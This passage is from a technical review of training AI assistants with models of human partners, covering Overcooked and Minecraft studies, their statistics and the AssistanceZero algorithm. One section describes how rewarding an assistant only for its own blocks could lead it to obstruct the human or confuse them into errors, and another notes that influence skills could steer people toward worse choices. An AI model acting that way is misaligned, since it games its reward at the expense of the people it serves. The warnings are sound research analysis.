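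The Minecraft recordings provide a little evidence that it matters whether people are recorded with a partner. Laidlaw and colleagues fitted one clone to nine episodes in which people had a helper and another to nine solo episodes. When predicting people with a helper, the first clone had a cross entropy of 2.06 and the second had 2.15. Fitting a clone to all 18 episodes lowered this to 1.99, so using assisted episodes instead of solo ones helped about as much as doubling the number of episodes. But the helper was an experienced player, and people may react differently to an AI that makes strange mistakes.

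### Learning from the recordings without a clone

One way to keep an agent from exploiting a clone is to train it without one. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents directly on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, with no simulator. They treated one player in each recording as the agent and the other as part of the environment. Each step gives a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The algorithm learns a value Q(s, a) by repeatedly moving it toward r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent would take next. The recorded next state already includes the partner's reaction, so the agent doesn't need a model of the partner.

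But the agent can exploit errors in Q much as it would exploit a clone, because the recordings can't correct the value of an action that nobody took. Hong and colleagues therefore used conservative Q-learning, which adds the following penalty, averaged over the recorded steps:

α [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)], with the sum over all possible actions a′.

Reducing it lowers high values in general and raises the value of the action the person took. The agent therefore needs good evidence to prefer an action that is rare in the recordings.

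The algorithm can still learn plans that nobody carried out in full. For example, a player in one recording may put a plate on a counter by mistake, and a player in another may pick up a nearby plate and serve the soup. By linking the two, the algorithm can learn that leaving a plate next to a partner may lead to a delivery. Hong and colleagues saw their agent do this with a person, who dropped an onion to pick up the plate. They checked that no pair in the recordings had done the same.

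Ten people tested the methods, with 30 games of 400 steps for each kitchen and method. The agent earned more reward than a clone used directly as the agent, a clone fitted only to the ten best recordings, and an agent trained by fictitious co-play, both in normal play and with new goals, such as a double reward when the person delivers the soup. Hong and colleagues did not include an agent trained with a clone, so the study does not show whether it is better to leave out the clone or to train against it.

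In a second experiment, soups made only of tomatoes earned double, but the agent's partner didn't know this. Hong and colleagues added a network that summarizes the partner's current strategy from the last few steps. The agent blocked people heading for the onions and stopped blocking them once they turned to the tomatoes. It earned more with people than versions without this network. With a scripted partner that always chose onions, all the agents scored about the same, so the gain probably came from changes in what people did.

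Hong and colleagues also point out that reward was much higher in the last 100 steps than in the first 100. That is weaker evidence of influence because every game starts with nothing cooking and the first soup takes time. They warn that an agent with the wrong goal could use the same skill to steer people toward worse choices.

### Partners guided by descriptions or slowed by human limits

Two methods from 2026 aim for more varied partners. In one, *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026) address the clone's tendency to average over people who play differently. They show eight recordings at a time to a vision-language model, which can describe images in words, and ask it for the thoughts that distinguish each player's behavior. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, which the method treats as the player's "inner speech". The clone then learns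 to predict actions from both the situation and these numbers.

During play, another network regularly produces new inner speech from the most recent images. A researcher can also start the clone with a written description of the behavior they want. One set of recordings could therefore provide several partners for training an agent, such as one who mostly fetches onions and another who mostly delivers.

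The Overcooked test used a human proxy instead of people. In Cramped Room, the guided clone and the proxy earned 151.8, compared with 115.8 for an otherwise similar clone without inner speech. In Asymmetric Advantages, the scores were 227.6 and 215.8. These scores measure how well the clones cook with the proxy, not how closely they resemble a person. Trivedi and colleagues tested the written descriptions on a robot arm, where a language model judged how well the behavior matched them. Replacing inner speech with random numbers still improved on the ordinary clone in that task, so the descriptions didn't account for all of the gain. The researchers suggest using the guided clones as training partners, but their main experiments don't include an agent trained that way.

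Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, train partners by reinforcement learning, without recordings, and give them some of the limits of human reactions and perception. The task is a moon-landing game in which one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters. A partner sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, takes another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key, and then has to pause before it can act again. Occasional longer delays simulate lapses of attention. The partner also doesn't notice changes in speed or tilt below a certain size. The limits vary between partners, so their abilities differ.

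Twenty people played the game alone. To check the limited partners, Simmons and colleagues used 22 measures to compare these people's play with that of the partners and of agents without limits. No people took part in testing the agents trained with the partners.

| | People | Limited partners | Agents without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from people's play | 1.19 (between two halves of the group) | 4.12 | 7.41 |
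| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Average main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Time to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |

The limits clearly bring the partners closer to people on most measures. However, the partners still correct a tilt in less than half the time people take, which is slightly faster than the agents without limits. They also leave both controls idle for less time than people do.

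Simmons and colleagues then trained agents with 45 limited partners and tested them with new artificial partners of four types. These agents averaged 250.8, about the same as agents from population-based training (251.7) and fictitious co-play (244.4). Training with more human-like partners did not produce a higher score in this test, but most of the test partners had no human limits. The researchers have planned a study in which 100 people will play with each type of agent. It should also show whether scores with artificial partners predict scores with people.

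## Tests with real people in Overcooked

A human proxy probably shares some of the clone's errors, so only games with people can show how much training with a clone helps. In three studies, people played Overcooked with clone-trained agents and with other agents. The clone-trained agents did better than the others in 2019. In 2021 they did worse than agents trained by a method that uses no human data, but in 2024 they did much better than agents trained by that same method.

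### Sixty people, one type of agent each

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned each of them one type of agent: trained by self-play, by population-based training, or with a behavior-cloned human model. Everyone played one 400-step game in each of the five kitchens, in the same order.

The clone-trained agent scored higher than the agents trained by self-play and population-based training in three kitchens, and about as high as the better of those two in the other two kitchens. Over all kitchens, it scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-based training agent (p < 0.01). In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, people scored higher with this agent than with another person. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the agent did best where the clone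 was a good model of people and reinforcement learning worked well. The clone was a poor model in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and five kitchens are too few to test it.

The p-values leave out 41 games, about one in seven. In some of these the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The participants knew that their partner was an AI, and Carroll and colleagues think some of them wanted to find out where it would break. With the uncooperative games restored, the lead over population-based training was still significant, but the lead over self-play had a p-value of 0.06. (For the overall difference between agents in this second analysis, they report p < 0.01, but the F statistic they give, 4.10 with 2 and 250 degrees of freedom,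 corresponds to 0.018.)

The researchers excluded fairly even numbers of games: 15 for the clone-trained agent, 15 for population-based training and 11 for self-play. But they chose which games to exclude by inspecting them, and how an agent plays may affect whether people cooperate with it. The analysis also seems to treat every game as independent, since its error term has 224 degrees of freedom and only 60 people took part. Games by the same person tend to be similar, so the true p-values are probably larger.

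The lead was smaller with people than with the proxy, perhaps partly because the two tests used different agents. Carroll and colleagues improved the training settings and updated the simulated results after the user study, but they did not repeat the games with people.

### Fictitious co-play

Strouse and colleagues tried to match or beat the clone-trained agent without human data. They used fictitious co-play, training their agent with 96 saved versions of 32 self-play agents as partners. Agents from separate training runs settle on different conventions, such as which side to pass an oncoming player on, and the versions saved early in training stand in for less skilled people.

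The study recruited 114 people on Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, and those four games were with different types of agent. There were five types, so each played about 456 games. Participants earned 10 cents per soup, and their average bonus of $6.74 implies about 3.4 soups per game.

The researchers published the scores as charts, but readers can roughly estimate the size of the differences from the test statistics. With n games per agent, a statistic of t corresponds to a difference of about t√(2/n) standard deviations, after allowing for differences between people.

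| Comparison in games with people | t | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Clone-trained agent over self-play | 4.5 | 0.30 |
| Fictitious co-play over the clone-trained agent | 7.8 | 0.52 |
| Fictitious co-play over population play | 8.2 | 0.54 |
| Fictitious co-play over self-play | 12.3 | 0.81 |
| Fictitious co-play over the same method with only fully trained partners | 14.4 | 0.95 |

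All five differences have p-values below 0.001. The first row confirms the main 2019 result in a larger study where everyone played with every type of agent. In population play, 32 agents learn together by playing in random pairs. The population-play agent and the clone-trained agent did not differ significantly in score, but people preferred the clone-trained one (p = 0.003). They also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to the clone-trained one, but only by a small margin (p = 0.047).

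The agents' use of the pots may partly explain the scores. People and the fictitious co-play agent used both pots about equally. All the other agents, including the clone-trained one, strongly preferred one pot. The 2019 clone-trained agent had used whichever pot suited the situation, so the 2021 version seems to have learned less about how people play.

### Maximum-entropy populations and GAMMA

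Separate training runs may still produce partners that play alike. Maximum-entropy population training therefore rewards a group of partners for being different from one another. If π̄ is the average of their policies, each partner's reward in state s becomes

r + α H(π̄(· | s)), where H(p) = −Σ p log p.

The entropy H is zero if all the partners always make the same move as each other. At a junction in Coordination Ring where half the partners always go clockwise and half always go anticlockwise, it is log 2, or about 0.69, so the group earns the bonus even though each partner is consistent. A new agent then trains with the finished group.

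Any such group contains a limited number of partners. Liang and colleagues proposed GAMMA, which uses recorded games to train a model that can generate new ones. One network, the encoder, reads a recording and summarizes the player's style in a list of 16 numbers, z. A second network, the decoder, predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. Training maximizes

E[Σ log p(a_t | z, history)] − β KL(q(z | recording) ‖ N(0, I)).

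The first term is the usual behavior-cloning objective, with the style z as an extra input. The second term keeps the styles close to a standard normal distribution, so that researchers can later sample new ones from it. Each training game uses a new z, so the partner's style changes from game to game. This addresses a problem with ordinary clones, which average over people who play differently.

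The recordings can come from people or from artificial partners. To combine the two, Liang and colleagues trained the model on games between artificial partners. They then encoded the human recordings, averaged the resulting styles, and sampled new styles near that average. They also adjusted the decoder to fit the human recordings.

They tested nine agents with 80 people recruited on Prolific, about half of whom called themselves novices at Overcooked. People played one-minute games in Counter Circuit and in a new kitchen based on it, Multi-strategy Counter. The new kitchen has both onions and tomatoes, and a player who adds the wrong one can ruin the soup. The table gives average scores for seven of the nine agents, with each soup worth 20 points.

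| Agent | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Clone-trained | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA, human recordings only | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA, maximum-entropy population only | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| GAMMA, maximum-entropy population and human recordings | 91.1 | 93.1 |

CoMeDi trains partners to score badly with one another so that their conventions differ. Its partners never learned to use tomatoes in the new kitchen, which explains the low score there.

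The clone-trained agent scored about twice as much as fictitious co-play in Counter Circuit and two and a half times as much in the new kitchen. In an earlier round of the study, which Liang and colleagues label as outdated, it scored 61.8 against 32.1 in Counter Circuit and 97.7 against 44.2 in the new kitchen. Training with the maximum-entropy population led to higher scores than training with the clone in Counter Circuit but lower scores in the new kitchen.

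GAMMA with both sources of data scored highest in both kitchens. Its lead over the best earlier method is given as 60% and 43% in the paper's text, but works out to 20% and 9% from the published scores. In the new kitchen, the best earlier method was the clone-trained agent, and GAMMA's lead over it was not significant (p = 0.426, corrected for testing many pairs of agents). Without the correction, the scores and their standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.05, so GAMMA may have a small real advantage there.

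With human recordings alone, GAMMA was not clearly better than an ordinary clone as a training partner. It led by 6 points in Counter Circuit (p = 0.01) and trailed by 8 in the new kitchen (p = 0.07). Its results can also depend heavily on how it is fitted. In the earlier round, a version whose encoder was also adjusted to the human recordings scored 91.8 in Counter Circuit but only 34.1 in the new kitchen.

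### Why the rankings differ

The amount of human data may be one reason for the reversal between 2021 and 2024, though the papers count it differently. Strouse and colleagues write that their clones had 12,000 steps per kitchen, compared with 18,000 in 2019. But the 12,000 includes every step of a game twice, once for each player, while the 18,000 includes it only once. The table counts every step twice for all the studies.

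| Study | Recordings per kitchen | Player steps per kitchen | Player steps per clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 12 to 17, about 1,200 steps each | 36,000 | 18,000 |
| Strouse and colleagues | 5, 1,200 steps each | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Liang and colleagues, Counter Circuit | 15, about 1,200 steps each | 36,000 | about 25,000 |
| Liang and colleagues, Multi-strategy Counter | 38, about 400 steps each | 30,000 | about 21,000 |

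The 2021 clones therefore had a third as much data as the 2019 clones, and perhaps a quarter as much as the 2024 Counter Circuit clone. The last two figures in the right-hand column assume that the clone was trained on 70% of the recordings. Zhang and colleagues used that split and say they processed the data the same way Liang and colleagues did.

The 2024 paper is also inconsistent about the number of recordings. Its main text assumes 20 to 50 per kitchen. One appendix gives the 15 and 38 in the table, and another gives 37 for Counter Circuit and 11 for the new kitchen. The last two numbers may be swapped, since 37 is close to 38 and 11 is about 70% of 15. If the new kitchen did have 11 recordings of 400 steps, its clone was trained on fewer than 9,000 player steps. The agent trained with that clone still scored 85.3, which would make a lack of data a weaker explanation for the 2021 result.

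The two versions of fictitious co-play also differed in scale. Liang and colleagues trained their agent with 24 partners for 100 million steps, while Strouse and colleagues used 96 partners and a billion steps. In Strouse and colleagues' tests with their proxy, the pair delivered 9.1 soups when the new agent had trained with 8 self-play agents, each saved at three stages, and 10.6 when it had trained with 32. The smaller group therefore explains a modest loss at most. Shorter training can't be the whole explanation either, because the agent trained with a maximum-entropy population also had 100 million steps and scored almost three times as much in Counter Circuit. The agents trained on human data had some advantage because they trained for 150 million steps.

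The choice of kitchens only partly explains the difference between the 2021 and 2024 results. The 2021 averages cover five kitchens and the 2024 study used only two, but in 2021 fictitious co-play roughly matched or beat the clone-trained agent in every kitchen, including Counter Circuit. The new kitchen explains more of the difference, because artificial partners can settle on one recipe and ignore the other, while human recordings show what people cook.

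Differences in the learning algorithm matter more for comparisons with the 2019 results. Carroll and colleagues' agents had no memory, and each learned a single kitchen. Strouse and colleagues' agents had memory, learned all five kitchens and saw the area around themselves as a small image. Memory should particularly help an agent trained with many partners, but the 2024 agents had it too, so memory doesn't explain why the ranking reversed.

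People adapt to their partners, which probably makes the differences between agents smaller, especially in the 2019 study. Participants in that study played all five games with the same type of agent and could get used to its habits, which Carroll and colleagues expect to help self-play agents most. In the later studies the type of partner kept changing, but people still got better at the game itself, and Liang and colleagues found that scores rose with the number of games played.

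None of the three studies varied these factors one at a time. The most likely explanation for the reversal is that the 2021 study used weak clones and a strong version of fictitious co-play, while the 2024 study used strong clones and a weak version of fictitious co-play.

### Does the partner have to be like a person?

The studies with people also give evidence on whether a clone helps in training only because it is varied and makes mistakes. Carroll and colleagues doubted this partly because population-based training should also make an agent robust, yet it did badly. But Strouse and colleagues suspect that the group of three agents in that training was too small to stay varied. Their own group of 32 agents, which also trained only with one another, scored about as well with people as the clone-trained agent did.

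The last row of the 2021 table is the best evidence that imperfect partners help. The two agents in that comparison differed only in whether they had trained with unskilled and half-trained versions of their partners, and the one that had did almost one standard deviation better with people. Neither agent trained on human data. In tests with the proxy, using partners with different network designs made up for part of the loss from leaving out the early versions, raising deliveries from 4.7 to 7.0, compared with 10.6 for the full method.

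Other results are harder to explain by variety alone. In 2019, the clone-trained agent had no clear lead in the two kitchens with the worst clones, but if any unskilled, erratic partner were enough, a poor clone should help as much as a good one. In 2024, one clone in the new kitchen was a better training partner than any of the three artificial populations, even though one of them included both beginners and experts.

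The most direct comparison is between the two versions of GAMMA that used the maximum-entropy population. Both learned from the same artificial partners, but only one also learned from human recordings. That version scored 10.0 points higher in Counter Circuit and 4.8 points higher in the new kitchen. Liang and colleagues did not test whether these differences were significant, but based on the standard errors they give for the scores, the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points in Counter Circuit and 4.1 in the new kitchen. The human data therefore probably helped in Counter Circuit, by about half a soup a minute, and may have helped in the new kitchen. The version with human data may also have trained for longer, which would explain part of the gain.

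Leaving out the artificial partners lowered scores more than leaving out the human recordings did. GAMMA trained on human recordings alone scored 31 points lower than the combined version in Counter Circuit and 16 points lower in the new kitchen. On this evidence, variety accounts for most of the benefit and human data for a smaller part. But the experiment used so few recordings that it gives little indication of how much a large human dataset could add.

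### Human studies from 2026

Four studies from 2026 tested new training methods with people. None included a clone-trained agent, so they can't show how such agents compare with the newer methods. They do add evidence on variety and on whether a proxy predicts results with people.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, produced imperfect partners on purpose and without human data. They train a partner to do the task while avoiding certain game states. The partner's reward becomes

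R − α Σ 1/(‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε), summed over the blocked states s̃,

so it loses more the closer the next state s′ is to a blocked one. If the blocked state lies on the shortest route to a pot, for example, the partner has to learn a detour. The method gradually avoids blocking states that are essential to the task, such as picking up a plate. The main agent plays half its training games with these partners and half with copies of itself.

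Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven types of agent in each of five kitchens, without knowing which agent they had. The new agent scored highest in every kitchen, both with people and with a proxy, and collided with people least often per soup delivered. In Counter Circuit, agents from separate training runs averaged 168 points when paired with each other if trained with the full method, and 38 if trained without the blocked partners. That test involved no people, but its result fits the idea that an agent needs to practise with imperfect partners.

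Zhang and colleagues trained self-play agents in many generated kitchens, saved each at three stages, and used the saved versions as partners to train a new agent, again in many kitchens. The new agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do. In the human study, 73 people each played 200 steps with six types of agent, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent scored highest with people and with the proxy, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the other five had trained specifically in them.

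*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) describes an agent that chooses among a few learned skills, each a way of playing that it keeps up for a while. During training, the agent earns a bonus if a skill leads to similar situations with different partners and to different situations from the other skills. Nineteen people completed games with this agent and with HiPT, an earlier agent that also chooses among skills. The paper reports scores by kitchen for games with people and for games with a human proxy.

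| Kitchen | HiPT, proxy | New agent, proxy | HiPT, people | New agent, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 93 | 150 | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 66 | 113 | 136 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 78 | 106 | 46 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 35 | 44 | 40 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 25 | 44 | 20 | 35 |

The proxy correctly predicted which agent would do better in all five kitchens, but not each pair's score. With the new agent, people scored 85 points more than the proxy in Asymmetric Advantages and 46 points less in Coordination Ring. A difference in game length can't explain this, because it would raise or lower all the scores together. In Counter Circuit, the new agent's lead was 9 points with the proxy and more than twice that with people.

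*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) trains an agent to recognize which of a set of practice teams the current game resembles, with a bonus for steering the game toward the play of the better teams. The study compared this agent with one trained with a maximum-entropy population and with a version of GAMMA built on such a population. Ten people played alone with the agents in three kitchens, and another twenty played in pairs, with one agent joining each pair.

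The new agent was significantly better than both other agents in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. In a kitchen called Pipeline, single players scored 251 with the new agent, 217 with the maximum-entropy agent (p = 0.039) and 174 with GAMMA (p = 0.0039). The second p-value is the smallest this test can give with ten people after correction, so all ten must have scored higher with the new agent than with GAMMA. The game in this study advanced only after everyone had moved, which removed time pressure, so the results may not apply to real-time games.

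GAMMA scored lower than the maximum-entropy agent in Pipeline, whereas in 2024 the version of GAMMA trained on a maximum-entropy population had scored higher than the population itself in both kitchens. Sheng and Paleja also tested the agents with a language model playing three personalities. With these partners, GAMMA averaged 159 points across all kitchens and team sizes, and the maximum-entropy agent averaged 134. A different kind of artificial partner may therefore also fail to predict which of two agents will score higher in a particular kitchen.

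In the studies that used a cloned proxy, the agent that did best with the proxy usually also did best with people. This was true in 2019 and 2021, and in the three 2026 studies that used one. The main exception is the 2024 study, where GAMMA with human data did no better than the clone-trained agent with the proxy in Counter Circuit but scored 38 points more with people. A proxy therefore seems useful for a first comparison of agents that never trained with a clone, but misleading for comparing them with agents that did. Even for the first comparison, these results may make the proxy look more reliable than it is. Strouse and colleagues, for example, used scores with artificial partners to choose which agents to test with people, so agents that would have done well only with people were never tested with them.

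### What a sound test needs

In all seven studies, the researchers' own method performed best. Researchers naturally spend more effort on their own method than on its rivals. Kang and colleagues, for example, tuned their method separately for each kitchen but followed the published implementations for the other methods. Fictitious co-play was the best agent in 2021 and the worst of nine in Counter Circuit in 2024, so readers can infer little about its strength as a rival from its name alone. In a fair test, every method would get the same amount of training and tuning, and the researchers would check that each reaches the scores its inventors reported.

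Researchers should state how many player steps the clone learned from and how many people produced them. They should also train agents with several clones per kitchen, instead of a single hand-picked one as in 2019.

To find out whether human likeness matters, researchers could fit a second clone to recordings of artificial players that score about as well as people and vary about as much. If the two clones have the same design and the same amount of data, they differ mainly in whom they copy. If human likeness helps, an agent trained with the human clone should do better with people than an agent trained with the other clone. If the two agents do equally well, recording people was unnecessary for that game.

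Such a difference may be small, so the study has to be large. Each agent needs about 15.7/d² games for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the 5% significance level. The clone-trained agent's lead over self-play in 2021 was about 0.3 standard deviations, which would require about 174 games per agent. Conclusions about a single kitchen need that many games in that kitchen. Zhang and colleagues had about 36 games per agent in each kitchen, enough to detect a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation. The formula assumes independent games, so if people play several games with each agent, the analysis has to account for the correlation between each person's scores.

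Researchers should fix the rules for excluding games before anyone sees the scores, because in 2019 the exclusions determined whether the lead over self-play was significant. Each person should also play more than one game with each agent, with the agents in random order. The first game with an agent shows how well it works with a stranger. The change in score over later games, compared with the change for other agents, shows how much people gain by learning to work around its habits.

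## The Minecraft building assistant, where the goal is hidden

In the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, only the human sees the blueprint of the house, so the assistant has to work out what to build from what the human does. This differs from Overcooked, where both players know they have to deliver soup. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to play the Minecraft game with a human model and then tested it with people.

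### One player and a hidden blueprint

Fixing the human model turns the game into a one-player problem, as in Overcooked, but now the assistant can't see the whole state. The full state consists of the visible world s and the goal θ. If the human model chooses its action with probability π̂_H(a_H | s, θ), the world changes according to

T'(s′ | s, θ, a_R) = Σ π̂_H(a_H | s, θ) T(s′ | s, a_R, a_H), summed over the human's actions a_H,

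and θ stays the same until the episode ends. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, describe this as a collection of ordinary one-player problems, one for each goal. At the start of an episode the assistant enters one of them without knowing which.

The assistant can keep track of its uncertainty with Bayes' rule. Let b(θ) be the probability it gives to goal θ. After the human takes action a_H in state s, the new probability is

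b′(θ) = b(θ) π̂_H(a_H | s, θ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The human model appears in both formulas. In the first, it chooses the human's actions, as the clone does in Overcooked. In the second, the same action probabilities determine how strongly each action counts as evidence for each goal.

Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistant is PSPACE-complete even if the game's rules are deterministic, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The hard cases in their proof are unusual because the human's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. People's actions usually reveal a lot, so it is often enough to solve the problem separately for each goal and weight the solutions by the goals' current probabilities. That is practical when the possible goals are a list of dishes or computer folders, but not when they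 are the 10^400 possible houses in Minecraft.

Fixing the human's behavior also means the planner doesn't have to choose it, as it does in the original reduction by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. There, the planner selects a rule at every step that assigns a human action to each possible goal. With A actions and G goals there are A^G such rules, or about 3.7 quadrillion for 6 actions and 20 goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reduces the computation by keeping only the human's best response.

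In more recent theoretical work, both players learn over many rounds. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint plan would have achieved. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. But their guarantee assumes that the human follows one of their algorithms, which real people may not do. Training with a model fitted to recordings avoids that assumption but depends on how well the model fits.

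### Wrong beliefs from a wrong human model

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* contains a small example that can be worked by hand. Two blocks are already stacked. A person places a third block, and a robot places the fourth. The "wide" shape has both new blocks beside the stack, and the "tall" shape has one beside it and one on top. Only the person knows which shape they want.

Suppose the robot expects the person to act as if they were alone and to choose at random among the useful moves. Someone who wants the wide shape then always places the block at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape does so half the time. If the robot's initial probability for "wide" is b, then after it sees a block at the side its probability is

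b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.25 this is only 0.4, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts their block on top, the robot is certain that they want the tall shape. A person who wants the wide shape therefore has no move that will get it whenever b is below 1/3.

But a person who thinks about the robot may act differently. If they want the tall shape, placing the block on top takes no extra effort and leaves no doubt, so they may always do that. A block at the side would then prove that the person wants the wide shape, and the robot's 40% estimate would be far too low. The paper proposes a robot that expects this kind of person. When it works with such a person, it finishes the right shape whatever its initial belief was.

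That robot also makes mistakes when its human model doesn't match the person. If the person does act as if alone and b = 0.25, a block at the side still leaves a 60% chance that they want the tall shape, but the robot is certain they want the wide one. A more sophisticated human model helps only if people behave as it predicts. The Minecraft assistant is closer to the first robot because the search in its piKL human model ignores the helper, although the clone that piKL starts from does react to a helper.

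*Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to notice. A robot that assumes this person is mostly rational concludes that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the other. In the paper's simulations, using a wrong model of the person reduced the accuracy of such conclusions much more than differences between kinds of irrationality did.

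In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), simulated people choose repeatedly among options while learning which ones they like. An assistant that ignored their learning could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

Theoretical work offers some reassurance. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) construct examples in which small errors in a human model lead to arbitrarily large errors about what the person wants. But they also identify assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error about what the person wants grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so a better model guarantees a tighter limit on the assistant's error about the goal.

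### Why PPO failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, the algorithm used for the Overcooked agents. They paired the assistant with a plain clone, gave them a random training-set house in each episode, and later tested them in 1,000 episodes with new houses. The table shows how much of the house the pair completed, how many blocks the clone had to place or break, and how much of the house the assistant built. The last row is for AssistanceZero, the algorithm they developed after PPO failed.

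| Assistant | House complete | Clone's block actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own blocks | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training on block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

A PPO agent that can see the blueprint finishes nearly the whole house within ten minutes, so the difficulty comes from hiding the blueprint. The agent then has to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time, with only a very noisy reward as feedback.

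Some of the noise comes from the partner. The clone places or breaks a block about once every seven or eight steps, and the assistant receives the same reward for those blocks as for its own. If each of them earned a point and they came at random times, the discounted return would vary with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / (1 − γ²)) ≈ 1.1,

where p is 200/1,500 and γ is 0.95, the discount factor used in training. That is slightly more than the assistant earns for one correct block. The assistant's own results are also noisy. A block that has a 60% chance of being right is worth placing, but it earns only 0.2 points on average and loses a point 40% of the time.

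At the start of training, nearly every block the assistant places or breaks is a mistake. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the clearest thing PPO can learn from this is that building loses points, so the assistant ends up building little or nothing. Once it stops building, it gets no more feedback about which blocks would have been right. The Overcooked agents that stood aside and let the clone cook got stuck in a similar way.

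To reduce the noise, they rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They also added a training term that compares the type of each block it places with the blueprint's type for that cell, which gives the assistant some guidance when it picks the right place but the wrong material. The term fades out over the first two million steps.

The best PPO assistant built 7% of the house. Even the small gains may not be reliable, since the fourth row of the table shows 3.5% built, while an appendix shows 0.0% for what appears to be the same combination. The appendix covers 21 versions of PPO, and in the worst one the assistant's own contribution was −14%, meaning it did more damage than good.

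### The danger of rewarding the assistant's own blocks

If the assistant is rewarded only for the blocks it places itself, the setup is no longer an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward "could be dangerous" because the assistant may learn to keep the human from acting so that it can take those actions itself.

Suppose ten blocks remain, and the two players would place five each. Before any discount for later blocks, the assistant gets 10 points under the shared reward, no matter who places the blocks, and 5 under the altered reward. If it gets in the human's way and places all ten itself, the altered reward doubles, while the shared reward stays the same or falls because the work takes longer.

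The assistant could also gain reward from human mistakes. If the person breaks a correct block, the altered reward doesn't penalize the assistant for the loss, but it gives the assistant a point for putting the block back. An assistant that confused its partner into breaking things could therefore score higher than a helpful one. The PPO assistants were too weak to show whether this would happen, with only 7% of the house built, but a more capable algorithm trained on the same reward might learn to exploit it.

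### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues concluded that predicting the goal and choosing actions should be separate tasks. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, whose search requires the rules and the score. In the Minecraft game, the assistant is not given the human's next action or the number of points a block will earn, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both.

Its neural network receives the history h of the episode and has four outputs:

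- a policy π, with a probability for each of the assistant's actions;
- a value V, which estimates the discounted reward still to come;
- a goal prediction p(θ | h), with a probability for each block type in each cell of the finished house;
- a human-action prediction p(a_H | h).

The goal prediction consists of 11,000 numbers, ten for each of the 1,100 cells, instead of one for each of 10^400 houses. This loses some information. If a house is either all stone or all wood, the network can give each type a 50% chance in every wall cell, but it can't represent that all the cells must match. This doesn't affect the estimated points for the next block, because the reward depends only on the block's own cell.

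Training minimizes the average over all steps of

D(π_search ‖ π) + 0.01 (V − G)² − 3 log p(θ | h) + λ D(p(θ | h) ‖ p_old(θ)) − log p(a_H | h),

where D is the KL divergence.

The first term moves the policy toward π_search, the action probabilities from the search, so the network can suggest good actions before the search begins. The second term compares the value estimate with G, the discounted reward that the pair went on to earn.

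The third term trains the network to predict the goal. In simulation the researchers know the blueprint, so they can use it as the correct answer, although the assistant never receives it as an input. The fourth term compares the new goal prediction with p_old, the prediction the network made when it collected the data. Without this term, the network tends to overfit to the houses it has seen most recently. The weight λ rises from 0 to 30 during training. The last term trains the network to predict what the human model did next.

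AssistanceZero never applies Bayes' rule explicitly, but the prediction that minimizes the third term on average is the correct Bayesian probability for a partner who acts exactly like the human model. With enough data, the network therefore learns approximately what the rule would give, including any false conclusions that follow from the human model's errors. If a person builds in a different order from the human model, the network could predict the wrong house, and more training with the same human model wouldn't correct this.

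### How the search works

Before each action, the assistant simulates possible continuations, 100 per action in training and 20 in tests. Each simulation has four steps:

1. The search picks an assistant action with the same rule as piKL, using the network's policy in place of the clone.
2. It draws a human action from the network's prediction.
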